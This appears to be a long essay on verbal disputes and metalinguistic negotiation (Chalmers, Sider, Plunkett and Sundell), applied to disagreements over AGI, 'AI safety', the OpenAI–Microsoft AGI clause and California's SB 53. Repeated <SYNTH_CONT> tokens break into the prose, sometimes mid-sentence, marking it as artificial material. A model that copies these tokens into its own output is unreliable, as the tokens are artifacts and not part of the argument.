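Suppose Lena and Omar disagree about whether a company ought to train a powerful new AI system. They agree on every forecast. There is a 1% chance that the system will kill all eight billion people alive, and a 99% chance that it will lead to medicines that save 100 million lives. On average, training it would kill 80 million people and save 99 million. Lena thinks the company ought to go ahead, but Omar thinks it ought not to, because nobody has asked the eight billion people whether they accept the risk.

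Lena and Omar can try the subscript gambit. They define "ought₁" as requiring whatever leads to the fewest deaths on average, and "ought₂" as requiring the company to avoid exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent. They agree that the company ought₁ to train the system and ought₂ not to, but they still disagree about whether it ought to train the system. Replacing "ought" with words such as "acceptable", "reckless" or "justified" won't help, because those words are also normative and raise the same question.

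Before deciding that they have reached bedrock, Lena and Omar should look for questions of fact they haven't discussed, which they can state without saying "ought". They may disagree about whether a rival would train the system anyway, whether waiting five years would make it safer, or whether most people would consent if asked. Lena may also have forgotten to count the people who would never be born if humanity died out, and counting them could reverse her conclusion.

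Lena and Omar can agree about all of it and still argue. Omar can ask whether Lena would let a drug company run a similar risk with people who didn't know about the trial. Lena can ask whether Omar opposes every new road, since roads also put people at risk of death without their consent. Either might change their mind, but not because of a definition. If a dictionary defined "ought" as "leads to the fewest deaths on average", Omar would still oppose training the system. So would a subjectivist who shared his preferences, and the company would still have to decide whether to train it. Better forecasts alone would not settle the dispute either, since Lena and Omar already agree about the size of the risk.

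The phrase "humanity's potential" in the broad definition of existential risk may also hide a moral disagreement. Two people could agree in detail about a future in which AI governs and humans live long, comfortable lives, but disagree about whether humanity would have lost anything important. Describing the scenario more fully might not help, because they disagree about its value.

### Is there a fact about what X is?

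Some externalists about meaning think that even an ordinary "What is X?" question is still worth answering after the parties have agreed on everything else. They hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, so "Pluto is a planet" could be true even if everyone arguing about it has mistaken beliefs about what "planet" means. Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson made this argument to Chalmers, who replied, as he did about freedom, that it would be fetishistic to value the extra knowledge much.

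Williamson's theory of vagueness is a good test of that answer. On this theory, people become tall at an exact height that nobody can discover. Suppose two people know that a man is 181 cm tall and how he compares with everyone else, but disagree about whether he counts as "tall". One of them is right, but Chalmers still calls their dispute verbal, because the only thing they don't know is where the boundary of a word falls. This seems correct, because they would learn nothing new about the man's height from the answer.

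Chalmers admits he can't settle whether intellectual values are objective. He rejects the view that his indifference to where "tall" begins is just a fact about his psychology, but accepts that if it were true, whether a dispute is verbal might depend on what people happen to value.

Externalists have a better example in water. People used the word for centuries before the major discovery that water is H₂O. But chemists could have reported this discovery without the word, by saying that the liquid in rivers and rain consists of molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Chalmers thinks that someone who knew enough about the composition, behaviour and distribution of the liquids around them could work out that "water" refers to H₂O. Earlier chemists who used the method of elimination would therefore still have had plenty to argue about. The externalist is right that asking what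 X is can lead to discoveries, but this doesn't show that anything important remains to be learned once people know everything else about X.

### Is intelligence a natural kind?

Theodore Sider thinks that some ways of dividing the world are objectively better than others. In *Ontological Realism*, Sider (2009) asks readers to imagine a world that is a solid block, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Someone could divide the block along a different plane and say only true things about the two parts, but would miss how the world is structured. He says that a concept that fits this structure "carves at the joints". He also accepts David Lewis's idea that such meanings act as "reference magnets". When several meanings fit the way people use a word about equally well, the word tends to refer to the one that best matches the world's structure.

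If "general intelligence" had a magnet of this kind, Chen's group and Quattrociocchi's group could mean the same thing by the term despite defining it differently. One group would have a worse theory of that thing. Asking whether general intelligence requires autonomy would then be like asking whether water contains hydrogen.

Sider (2017), in *Substantivity in Feminist Metaphysics*, turns the idea into a test. A sentence is nonsubstantive if it would be true on one candidate meaning and false on another, where both meanings fit the word's role and carve at the joints equally well. "Pluto is a planet" is nonsubstantive because astronomers could have chosen an equally good meaning that included Pluto. "At least one planet orbits the sun" is substantive because every candidate meaning includes Jupiter. By the same test, "a pocket calculator has general intelligence" is a substantive falsehood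 because it is false on every serious definition. "AGI has arrived" may be true on one side's definition and false on the other's, in which case it is substantive only if one definition carves at the joints better.

Sider thinks a concept can carve at the joints without belonging to physics, as long as it plays a role in a theory that explains causes and effects. The kind it picks out can be defined by its function, so brains and computer chips could both have general intelligence if a single concept explained what they can do.

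*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes what such a kind might look like. It compares human intelligence to a biological species, whose members share many properties because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those properties together. Its boundaries are fuzzy, and individual members vary. In people, reasoning, memory and perception tend to come together, and mechanisms such as brain development and executive control help keep them together when something disturbs them. An AI system would have to show a similar cluster of its own. High scores on a checklist of separate abilities would not show that any mechanism held those abilities together.

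Researchers could test this theory on AI models without mentioning intelligence. They could train a model in mathematics alone and see whether its planning and memory improved too, or restrict its memory and see which other abilities it lost. If abilities rise and fall together, a sudden gain in mathematics is a warning that untested skills, such as deceiving people, may have improved too. If they don't, evaluators will have to test each dangerous skill separately.

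There are reasons to doubt that the word has a magnet. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), human intelligence is the only general intelligence that anyone can study. The paper tries to distinguish the properties that any general intelligence must have from those that humans merely happen to have, which is hard to do with one example. Chemists could compare many samples of water, but researchers who want to count language models as a second example must first decide whether the models have general intelligence, and Chen's and Quattrociocchi's groups disagree about that.

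Test scores alone won't settle the matter either. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) distinguishes realism, which holds that intelligence is a real property that benchmarks only approximate, from approaches that rely purely on measurement. Measurement alone can't show that two tests measure the same property. Two people could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether one underlying ability explains them all. But they would be disagreeing about causes, and could do so without the word "intelligence".

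Knoll objects that Sider makes a strong metaphysical assumption, that there is a deep objective structure, and recommends a more general test that compares equally good meanings without assuming this. Disputes about AI risk don't require us to decide whether Sider's metaphysics is right. If general intelligence is a real kind, "What is general intelligence?" is a good question, but the experiments that would answer it can be described without using the term.

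### Talking past each other about real questions

Sider's test applies to sentences and Chalmers's to disputes between particular people, so the two can give different results, as Knoll shows with the sentence "the pope is a bachelor". "Bachelor" could mean any unmarried man or only one who is free to marry. The pope is a bachelor only in the first sense, and neither meaning seems to fit the world better, so the sentence is nonsubstantive by Sider's test. But if Ada and Bertie both mean "unmarried man", and they disagree about the sentence because Bertie thinks the pope has a wife, their disagreement is real.

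Brendan Balcerak Jackson argues that a merely verbal dispute arises when people are trying to answer slightly different questions without realising it. Either question may still be substantive, and Knoll agrees with him on this. Balcerak Jackson would therefore first ask what question each person is trying to answer, and only then whether that question has any substance. This can prevent a premature verdict on a dispute over "AI is an unacceptable risk". If one person is asking how likely a disaster is and the other is asking who has the right to impose one, they are talking past each other, but neither question is empty. Once they notice this, they may find that they disagree about the answers to both.

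Knoll adds that the two kinds of verdict can still be evidence for each other. If a word has several equally good meanings, people are more likely to be using it differently, and if competent speakers have long used it differently, it probably has several good meanings. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that people are using "intelligence" differently even before examining a particular dispute.

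### Deep conceptual disagreements

Cohnitz complains that the exception for bedrock disputes lets philosophical disputes "get off the hook too easily". Philosophers often argue about fundamental things in fundamental words, so the exception could exempt nearly all their disputes from the charge of being verbal. He thinks people can also talk past each other at the most basic level, where they have no neutral words that would help them discover it.

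Cohnitz borrows an example from Chalmers in which two apples are on a table. Humans say that there are two objects. Martians say there are three, because they also count the pair of apples as an object. They could try to settle this by agreeing that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But the humans may insist that there are really no m-objects, and the Martians that there are really three objects. Cohnitz suggests that the two sides may have different basic concepts of existence, which neither can explain to the other. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. It isn't merely verbal, because no distinction available to both sides would end it, but the two sides don't disagree about the apples either.

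Chalmers can answer that a bedrock dispute requires both parties to use the same basic concept, so the human and the Martian aren't having a bedrock dispute if their concepts differ. But he also thinks people can share a bedrock concept and apply it very differently. One community might say that only humans are conscious and another that flies are too, and both could mean the same thing by "conscious". For this reason he rejects charity, the principle behind Hirsch's test, as a guide to such words. If people who share a concept can disagree this much, though, it's unclear what would show that two people had different concepts.

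Cohnitz's own approach has the opposite weakness. He identifies what people mean by a word with how they would apply it to fully described situations after ideal reflection. If the descriptions contain no moral words, a Kantian and a consequentialist who still disagreed after ideal reflection would automatically count as meaning different things by "right", which rules out by definition the possibility that one of them is wrong about ethics. Cohnitz also concedes that his definitions can't establish which philosophical disputes are merely conceptual, and that anyone who considers them merely conceptual needs independent evidence.

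There is some evidence that Lena and Omar share a concept. Both use "ought" to settle what the company should do, expect others to act on the answer, and would blame the company for ignoring it. This doesn't prove they mean exactly the same thing, but even if they don't, a new pair of definitions won't end their dispute.

### Telling an exhausted vocabulary from an empty dispute

When people insist that they still disagree but can't say how, the following checks help to tell whether the disagreement is real or merely verbal. None of them is decisive alone.

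1. Find out whether the language has run out of words or only the people have. They may not know the field well, and a specialist might be able to state their disagreement in a sentence. A dispute is bedrock only if nobody could restate it in more basic terms.

2. Offer each person a translation of the other's claim. In a mix-up between a riverbank and a financial bank, both people will accept the translations, and their dispute ends. By contrast, a philosopher who says that tables exist won't accept "there are particles arranged like a table" as a translation, and neither will an opponent who believes in the particles but not in tables. Sider calls such translations "hostile". In the AI case, Omar would reject "training the system would cost more lives on average" as a translation of his view. But a hostile translation doesn't prove that the disagreement is real, because people who are talking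 past each other can't always tell.

3. Bar the whole family of related words, then ask what someone who knew everything else would still want to know. Someone who knows Pluto's size, shape and orbit could ask only what people call it. Someone who knows every effect of training the AI system could still ask whether to train it.

4. Let one side keep the word, and offer the other a new one. Suppose people agree about what current AI models can do but not about whether to call them AGI. If one side gives up "AGI" and loses nothing it wanted to say about the models, the dispute was empty. If Lena kept "ought", Omar would need another word to say that the company should not go ahead, and any word that did the same job would do. If someone rejects every substitute and insists on having that particular word, they are probably arguing over how people should use it.

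## Recognising an argument over how a word should be used

Someone who rejects every substitute for a word may understand what the other side means by it but still want people to apply that word to some things and not to others. Philosophers call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when the speakers argue over how people should use a word by using it in competing ways.

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) builds the idea on an observation by the linguist Chris Barker. Someone who hears "Feynman is tall" normally learns something about the physicist Richard Feynman's height. But suppose a visitor at a party can already see exactly how tall Feynman is, and asks what counts as tall in this country. Another guest answers, "Around here, Feynman is tall." The visitor learns only that the local standard for "tall" is no higher than Feynman's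 height. Barker calls this a metalinguistic use, because the guest conveys how to use "tall" by using it.

If a third guest says that Feynman isn't tall, the guests disagree about the local standard. They could settle this by finding out how people there talk. Plunkett and Sundell also consider disputes in which there is no standard to find out. Oscar and Callie have both just tasted the chilli they are cooking. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and nobody has settled where "spicy" begins in their kitchen, so each is recommending a threshold by speaking as if it were already in force. The threshold matters to them because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they all call a dish spicy.

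People can negotiate over more than words like "tall" and "spicy", whose thresholds shift with the context. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the 20th century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat was and which races he had won. If one speaker uses "athlete" to include animals and the other uses it only for people, each says something true in their own sense of the word. They still disagree about which sense the list should use.

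*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) distinguishes arguing over a word's threshold on a particular occasion from arguing over its standing meaning. For example, people may argue about how much money makes someone "rich" for tax purposes, or one of them may insist that being rich is really a matter of emotional fulfilment.

The emotional definition of "rich" is what Charles Stevenson, in a 1938 paper, called a persuasive definition. Stevenson argued that in many ordinary-looking disputes the speakers press each other to change what a word describes while keeping the approval or disapproval that goes with it. Someone who says that true riches are emotional wants listeners to transfer their admiration for wealth to something else. Plunkett and Sundell think Stevenson noticed something important, but they don't adopt his theory that moral words have a special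 emotive meaning. They also think people negotiate over many other aspects of meaning, such as how hot food must be to count as "spicy".

### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

Plunkett and Sundell developed the idea to answer an argument that R.M. Hare made famous in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Hare imagines a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals. (The example relies on a crude stereotype, as Plunkett and Sundell point out.) The missionary and the islanders both use "good" as their general word of praise, but the missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, and the islanders to people who collect more scalps than average. They seem to disagree, and Hare infers that they must mean the same thing by "good". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

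1. The missionary and the islanders really disagree about who is good.
2. If they really disagree, what they literally say must conflict.
3. What they literally say is very unlikely to conflict unless they mean the same thing by "good".
4. So they very probably mean the same thing by "good".

Plunkett and Sundell reject step 2. On their account, people disagree when they accept things that one person could not rationally accept together, such as incompatible beliefs or plans. People can therefore disagree without ever speaking to each other. David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about philosophical method, although Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born.

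People can convey conflicting beliefs without literally contradicting each other. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies that it has two. On a well-known but disputed theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first speaker believes and conveys that there is exactly one proton, which is false, so the two have a real disagreement about physics.

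Unlike the helium speakers, Oscar and Callie may mean different things by their words. Oscar thinks they should use "spicy" in a way that covers the chilli, and Callie thinks they shouldn't. Their disagreement would be obvious if they said this outright, and expressing their views less directly doesn't make those views compatible.

The missionary and the islanders could therefore disagree even if they meant different things by "good". Plunkett and Sundell don't claim to have shown that the meanings differ. They conclude that a real disagreement isn't enough to show that two speakers share a meaning, so anyone who thinks they do needs other evidence.

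They also concede that basic words such as "good" are the hardest for their account. A negotiation is about how people *should* use a word, so if the contested word is "should", the parties cannot state their disagreement without using the word they are disputing. The account therefore works better for "athlete" than for "ought". It does little for Lena and Omar, who agreed on every forecast but disagreed about whether a company ought to train a dangerous AI system, because asking how they ought to use "ought" would return them to their original question.

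### Signs of a negotiation

People who seem to misunderstand each other may in fact be negotiating how to use a word. A British speaker says that burgers at a certain restaurant come with chips, and an American denies it. If neither has noticed the difference in dialect, the dispute is merely verbal and ends when someone explains that the British call French fries "chips". But suppose the two know about the difference and are deciding how to word a menu for the catering company they work for. They can still argue over whether burgers come with "chips", because customers will order based on what they read.

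Plunkett and Sundell also use the "chips" example against externalists, who might say that the community or the world fixes one meaning for "athlete", so one side in the radio debate was wrong. No plausible version of externalism gives "chips" a single meaning in Britain and America. Externalists therefore have to accept that some disputes are negotiations, though how many remains an open question.

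Three signs, taken together, make a negotiation likely.

- The parties agree on the facts, including the facts about usage. Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, describes two people arguing over whether Buffalo, New York, is in the American Midwest. One cites the official census region, which leaves New York out. The other knows this and doesn't care, because Buffalo's industrial history and dialect make it Midwestern. If both had meant to follow the official definition and one had misremembered it, looking it up would have ended the dispute.
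- The quarrel survives an offer of two separate words. People who have misunderstood each other will usually accept the offer with relief. Buffalo's defender probably won't settle for "culturally Midwestern" while the other side keeps "Midwestern". A refusal proves little by itself, since people who disagree about a bedrock concept will reject new words too.
- People treat things differently once they apply the word to them. They may blame someone for an act, give a problem priority, or permit something they would otherwise forbid. Calling Secretariat an athlete makes him eligible for a certain kind of esteem. To find out what depends on a word, ask what the parties expect others to do after accepting the label.

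The last sign has exceptions. Plunkett and Sundell allow that people sometimes negotiate over how to use a word just to pass the time, and then there may be no better or worse answer. Such a dispute is both a negotiation and merely verbal.

What people argue about can also differ from why they argue. Plunkett and Sundell give the example of Martha and George, who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car together. Similarly, the radio debate was about the word "athlete", but the speakers may have cared about it because they disagreed over whether horses deserve that kind of praise. The reason for an argument is a good place to look for the residual disagreement, since people can often state that reason without the contested word.

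Negotiations also differ in how many people someone is trying to persuade and for how long, which affects how to handle them. Oscar needs to persuade only Callie, and only for one meal. A guest on sports radio is also addressing thousands of listeners, and may keep arguing long after giving up on persuading the other guest. Someone who wants the whole country to change how it uses "athlete" needs much stronger reasons than Oscar does.

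The reasons for using a word one way rather than another can be scientific as well as moral or practical. A plant biologist says that a tomato is a fruit, and a chef denies it. Plunkett and Sundell think the biologist's definition is objectively better in a biology classroom, because it groups things that belong together in nature, while the chef's is more useful in cooking. An argument over how to use a word can therefore have a right answer, or at least a better one, even when what each side says is true in its own sense of the word.

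### Whether a present-day harm is an AI safety problem

Suppose Nadia and Felix advise a foundation whose rules reserve its only fund for "AI safety". A government office's AI system has wrongly stopped benefit payments to 2,000 people. Nadia says this is an AI safety problem. Felix says it isn't, because AI safety is about keeping control of systems far more capable than this one. Nadia replies that people went without food because an AI system failed, and that she can't think of a clearer failure of safety.

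Nadia and Felix's dispute shows all three signs. They agree about what the system did and how many people it hurt. Each also knows that some people use "AI safety" broadly and others narrowly. A colleague suggests that Nadia say "AI harm" and Felix say "AI control", but neither will let the other keep "AI safety", because the funding is tied to that term.

The colleague could then ask whether Nadia would still object if the foundation set up a second fund of the same size for present-day harms. If she would then accept Felix's use of the phrase, her objection was about money. If she would still object, she has another reason to care about the phrase. She may think that engineers fix "safety" problems sooner than other kinds.

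Either way, Nadia and Felix can discuss which problem the foundation should fund first without using the term "AI safety". They may disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, or whether fixing today's systems would help people learn to control later ones. They may also disagree about how to weigh a harm that has already happened against a possible catastrophe.

Felix and Nadia should check that they have the same decision in mind. If Felix is thinking about the fund and Nadia about how the foundation's annual report should describe the incident, they could both get what they want. They would be talking past each other because they want the definition for different purposes, which is easy to miss when everyone has noticed that the argument is about a word.

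Rudolph offers a model that separates the two things a claim like Nadia's can do. A standard theory of conversation, due to Robert Stalnaker, represents what speakers have left open as a set of possible worlds. Each accepted assertion removes the worlds in which it is false. This theory doesn't easily account for Nadia and Felix's dispute, because they have no relevant factual possibilities left to rule out. Rudolph replaces the worlds with pairs (w, i), where w is a possible world and i is an interpretation that assigns meanings to words.

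The table shows whether "the stopped payments were an AI safety problem" is true in each of two possible worlds, under each of two interpretations of "AI safety".

| | i₁: any serious harm from AI | i₂: only loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| w₁: the AI system stopped the payments | True | False |
| w₂: a clerk stopped the payments | False | False |

If nobody yet knew who or what had stopped the payments, accepting Nadia's claim would leave only (w₁, i₁), which would settle both the cause and the use of the phrase. But Nadia and Felix already know that w₁ is the actual world, so only (w₁, i₁) and (w₁, i₂) are left. Accepting her claim would remove i₂, and accepting his denial would remove i₁. Whether the sentence is used to settle the facts, the use of the phrase, or both therefore depends on what the speakers have already settled.

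### When people deny that they are arguing about a word

Felix might protest, as many people in his position would, that he is simply telling Nadia what AI safety is, not arguing about a phrase. Rudolph reports a similar objection from Herman Cappelen, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*. If both speakers deny they are negotiating over a word, the diagnosis implies they are badly mistaken about their own conversation.

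Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers are usually right about what matters most to them, which is that they disagree and that the disagreement is worth having. The diagnosis is consistent with both judgements. Linguists are divided on the technical question of whether the conflict lies in the literal meaning of their sentences or in something the speakers convey indirectly, so there is no reason to expect Felix to know.

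Speakers may also have a tactical reason to resist restating their view without the disputed word. At a political rally, someone arguing about "freedom" depends on the feelings the audience already has about the word. Even an accurate restatement without it might lose the audience's support. Plunkett and Sundell think restating a dispute suits a philosophy seminar better than a rally.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the diagnosis harder to refute, because its defenders can explain away any denial. It helps to ask whether the speaker treats their definition as something that could be wrong. If Felix would widen his definition after learning that the same design flaw causes both wrongly stopped payments and loss of control, he may be trying to find out what AI safety involves, not just recommending how to use the phrase. He and Nadia might then share a meaning that neither has fully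 worked out.

Sometimes only one side denies that the dispute is about words. Rudolph's main example is the 1619 Project, a collection published by the *New York Times Magazine* in 2019 that puts slavery at the centre of American history. In the opening essay, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that one of the primary reasons "the colonists" declared independence was to protect slavery. A group of historians objected that many colonists opposed slavery, and insisted that the project's errors were "matters of verifiable fact". The project's defenders considered the disagreement a matter of interpretation. They could grant that many colonists opposed slavery and still ask how many must have shared a motive before it can be attributed to "the colonists". The magazine later changed the phrase to "some of the colonists" and called this a clarification.

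Rudolph argues that in such cases the side that sees a question of interpretation is usually right about the kind of dispute it is, provided that both sides agree on what happened and use the words differently. The example also weakens Cappelen's objection, because when one side says a dispute is factual and the other denies it, one of them must be mistaken about the conversation, whatever theory of language is correct.

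It might seem that anyone can now escape refutation by redefining a word. Rudolph imagines someone who says that broccoli is a fruit and, when told that it has no seeds, rejects that way of classifying fruit. Someone else says that only landowners are "eligible voters", knowing that the law disagrees. Both have turned a factual dispute into one about words, but they have terrible reasons for the usage they want. Rudolph lists four grounds for criticising a usage:

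- It departs from how nearly everyone speaks, without a good reason.
- It makes a moral wrong harder to recognise, or helps people commit one.
- It groups things in a way that has no scientific merit.
- The speaker has adopted it in bad faith, for example by holding opponents to a stricter standard than allies.

None of these is decisive. Activists who insisted that forced sex within marriage was rape defied both common usage and the law, with good reason. Astronomers upset many people when they redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, but any scientifically respectable definition would have had to either exclude Pluto or include many similar objects.

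People who call a dispute factual may also be trying to set a rule for how a word is used. Rudolph compares them to a parent who says "we don't jump on the bed in our house" to a child who is jumping on the bed. When Felix says that stopped payments simply aren't an AI safety problem, he may mean that nobody should even consider using the phrase so broadly. Nadia can ask him which facts would change his mind. If there are none, he should still give her a reason for his definition.

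### Whether negotiation explains disagreements about value

In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques (2017) accepts that metalinguistic negotiations exist and are important. But she objects to Sundell's (2016) claim that they can fully account for evaluative disputes about beauty and taste, arguing that they are neither sufficient nor necessary for such disputes.

To show that it isn't sufficient, she describes an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise a brilliant painter. He becomes infatuated with her and writes that her painting is beautiful. If he then argued with a colleague over how to use "beautiful", his reasons for the use he wanted would have nothing to do with art. The two critics could negotiate over the word without having an aesthetic disagreement.

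Marques argues that a disagreement about whether a painting is beautiful need not involve a quarrel over how to use "beautiful". Two people can disagree about the painting without sharing a conversation or any common purpose. She also cites experiments by Liao and colleagues, who found that aesthetic adjectives don't behave like "tall" or "long". People can judge something beautiful without the immediate conversation supplying a standard.

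Plunkett and Sundell's 2013 article contains a possible answer to the point about strangers. They discuss people on two distant planets who apply "morally right" by different standards and have never heard of each other. These people already disagree, because they have incompatible views about which standard should guide how they live. If they meet, they may express the disagreement by arguing over how to use "morally right". But this answer concedes a good deal to Marques, since it means the disagreement existed before anyone negotiated over a word.

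As with the art critic, finding that two people are negotiating over a word doesn't reveal whether they disagree about values. Felix may want to keep "AI safety" narrow because he thinks losing control of AI would be worse than any present harm, or because the foundation pays his salary out of the same fund. Nadia would hear him say the same things in either case.

Rast (2017), in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, notes that Marques's objection does not affect the 2013 claim, because that claim is about many value disputes, not all. Rast agrees that many such disputes are about words, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards. The test case is whether waterboarding is torture. Alice follows the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. Bob follows a former practice of the US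 Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function.

Plunkett and Sundell say the dispute is worth having because of the role that "torture" plays in moral and legal decisions. Rast asks whether that role settles which definition is right. If it does, Bob would have no reason to resist the UN definition in a society that never punished torture, but he and Alice could still disagree about whether waterboarding was torture. If it doesn't, they go on talking past each other. Alice wants people to punish waterboarding and Bob doesn't, so each promotes the definition that would bring about the result they want.

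According to Rast, people normally condemn an act because it is torture, rather than classifying it as torture because they want to condemn it. "We should punish waterboarding, so it is torture" is therefore a bad argument. Alice would do better to show that Bob's definition leaves out much of what people recognise as torture, and that waterboarding has those features. Whether to punish waterboarding is a separate question.

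Rast distinguishes two layers of meaning. Competent speakers share a loose core meaning, which is enough for everyday purposes. They may still disagree about the noumenal meaning, Rast's term for what the word really stands for. "Atom" used to mean the smallest indivisible building block of matter. When atoms turned out to be divisible, people had to revise the definition to describe the world correctly. Rast thinks that people arguing about "torture" or "good" are usually trying to do the same.

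Rast is right about which arguments Alice should use. But Plunkett and Sundell can accept this, because they distinguish people's reasons for starting an argument from reasons that would justify one side's definition. In their tomato example, facts about the world can also make one definition better than another. Rast adds the rule that people in such arguments should defend a label by pointing to features of the thing itself and leave the consequences until later.

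The rule suits "torture" better than "AI safety". Unlike atoms, AI safety may have no hidden nature for Nadia and Felix to discover, and a foundation can reasonably define its funding programme by what it wants to achieve. But Nadia still has to show separately that the harm was serious, because wanting to pay for work on stopped payments is no evidence of that.

### How far this differs from Chalmers

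Chalmers had already allowed that arguments over words such as "torture" can matter. If Alice and Bob agree on everything about waterboarding except whether to call it torture, their dispute is verbal by his definition but not merely verbal, since they care about what follows from the label. Plunkett and Sundell would add that Alice and Bob genuinely disagree about how to use the word, which is compatible with this. (Rudolph, like Kocurek, keeps "merely verbal" for misunderstandings, so no negotiation can be merely verbal in her sense.)

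The two approaches give different results when the parties restate their dispute. Plunkett and Sundell say that Alice and Bob can restate theirs as "should we use 'torture' in a way that covers waterboarding?" and still think it worth having. Under Chalmers's method, this restatement doesn't count, because it bears on the original dispute only through a question about language. Alice and Bob would instead look for a question such as "may interrogators waterboard prisoners?" If Alice says no and Bob says yes, they have a moral disagreement that would remain whatever they called the practice. If both say no, they may still argue about "torture" because they expect the word to influence people who haven't made up their minds.

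The two accounts also lead to different advice. Chalmers wants people who are arguing about a word to say so openly, which is the best policy for anyone trying to find out what a dispute is about. Plunkett and Sundell explain that a campaigner might refuse because giving up the word "torture" could lose them public support that no paraphrase would regain. Nadia and Felix are advising a foundation and don't need to win public support, so they lose little by being open. They can first decide which work deserves the money, then propose wording for the fund's rules that reflects that decision.

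## When law, money or policy depends on a definition

Nadia and Felix had a reason to argue over "AI safety", because their foundation's rules attached money to the phrase. Laws, contracts and budgets often attach consequences to words. If either person in a dispute over such a word cares about the consequences, the dispute isn't merely verbal, even if they agree on every fact.

### The consequence test

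To find out whether anything depends on a contested word:

1. Find a rule, contract or budget that uses it.
2. Look up the definition there, and find out who applies it. This may be a court, a regulator or a panel of experts.
3. Replace that definition with the other party's, leave everything else alone, and list what would change. Somebody might owe money, need permission or face prison.
4. Look for a real or likely case that falls under one definition and not the other. If there isn't one, the choice of definition makes no difference for now.

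James asked what practical difference it would make if one side of a dispute were right. The consequence test concerns the difference it would make if people adopted one side's usage, which can be large even when neither side is wrong about anything. Finding no consequences is weaker evidence than finding some, because a word that appears in no document can still matter through the feelings it arouses.

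When a word does have consequences, people can be arguing about any of three questions:

- What does the text mean now? Lawyers and judges answer this from the wording, the definitions in the text and earlier rulings.
- What should the text say? Legislators and negotiators have to answer this, and metalinguistic negotiation, arguing over a word's use by using it, belongs here.
- What is the world like? This is a matter for engineers, scientists and investigators.

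Evidence on one question may be useless for another. New York's tax bulletin settles whether a burrito counts as a sandwich for sales tax. A chef's opinion about sandwiches isn't evidence on that question, though it might persuade the state to change the bulletin. Neither the bulletin nor the chef's opinion shows whether a particular burrito contains beans.

### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the meaning of "AGI", because Microsoft would lose them if OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies tried to decide when that would be. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for such a large contract. In December 2024, The Information reported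 that an agreement from the previous year instead defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

These definitions can easily conflict. A popular chatbot with advertising might earn $100 billion without being able to do anyone's whole job. A system that outperformed people at most work might earn much less if competitors offered something just as good for almost nothing.

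In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, and Microsoft (2026) published a summary. The table compares the two announcements.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
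| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, with or without AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud | Until AGI | Ended |

Under the October terms, revenue and research rights could depend on how a panel defined AGI. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in February 2026, when the *Nature* article appeared. If the panel had used that article's definition, OpenAI could have stopped sharing its revenue, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to the research methods nearly five years early. If the panel had required autonomy, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues do, neither change would have happened. Microsoft's rights to models and products would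 have lasted through 2032 under either definition.

OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition and Microsoft from a strict one, which is presumably why they wanted an outside panel to decide. But OpenAI's announcement didn't include a definition for the panel to apply, and in February the companies said only that the definition in their contract had not changed.

The April agreement made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention AGI, but it doesn't mention research methods either, which leaves some doubt about that part of the deal. OpenAI's president welcomed people to "the AGI era" later in the year, but by then the revenue payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

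The companies in effect used the method of elimination on their own contract. They replaced "until AGI" with a date and a cap on the total, both of which accountants can check. They could do this without agreeing on what AGI is, and the change doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California

California couldn't avoid its contested term so easily, because reducing catastrophic risk was the purpose of the law. The state enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model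 does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The definition of risk excludes risks from information already public in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

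In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, by contrast, a "catastrophe" meant the death of 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, which is about 16 million times the 51 casualties that could be enough in California. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe from AI is very unlikely may therefore not disagree with a California official who considers catastrophic risk a routine concern.

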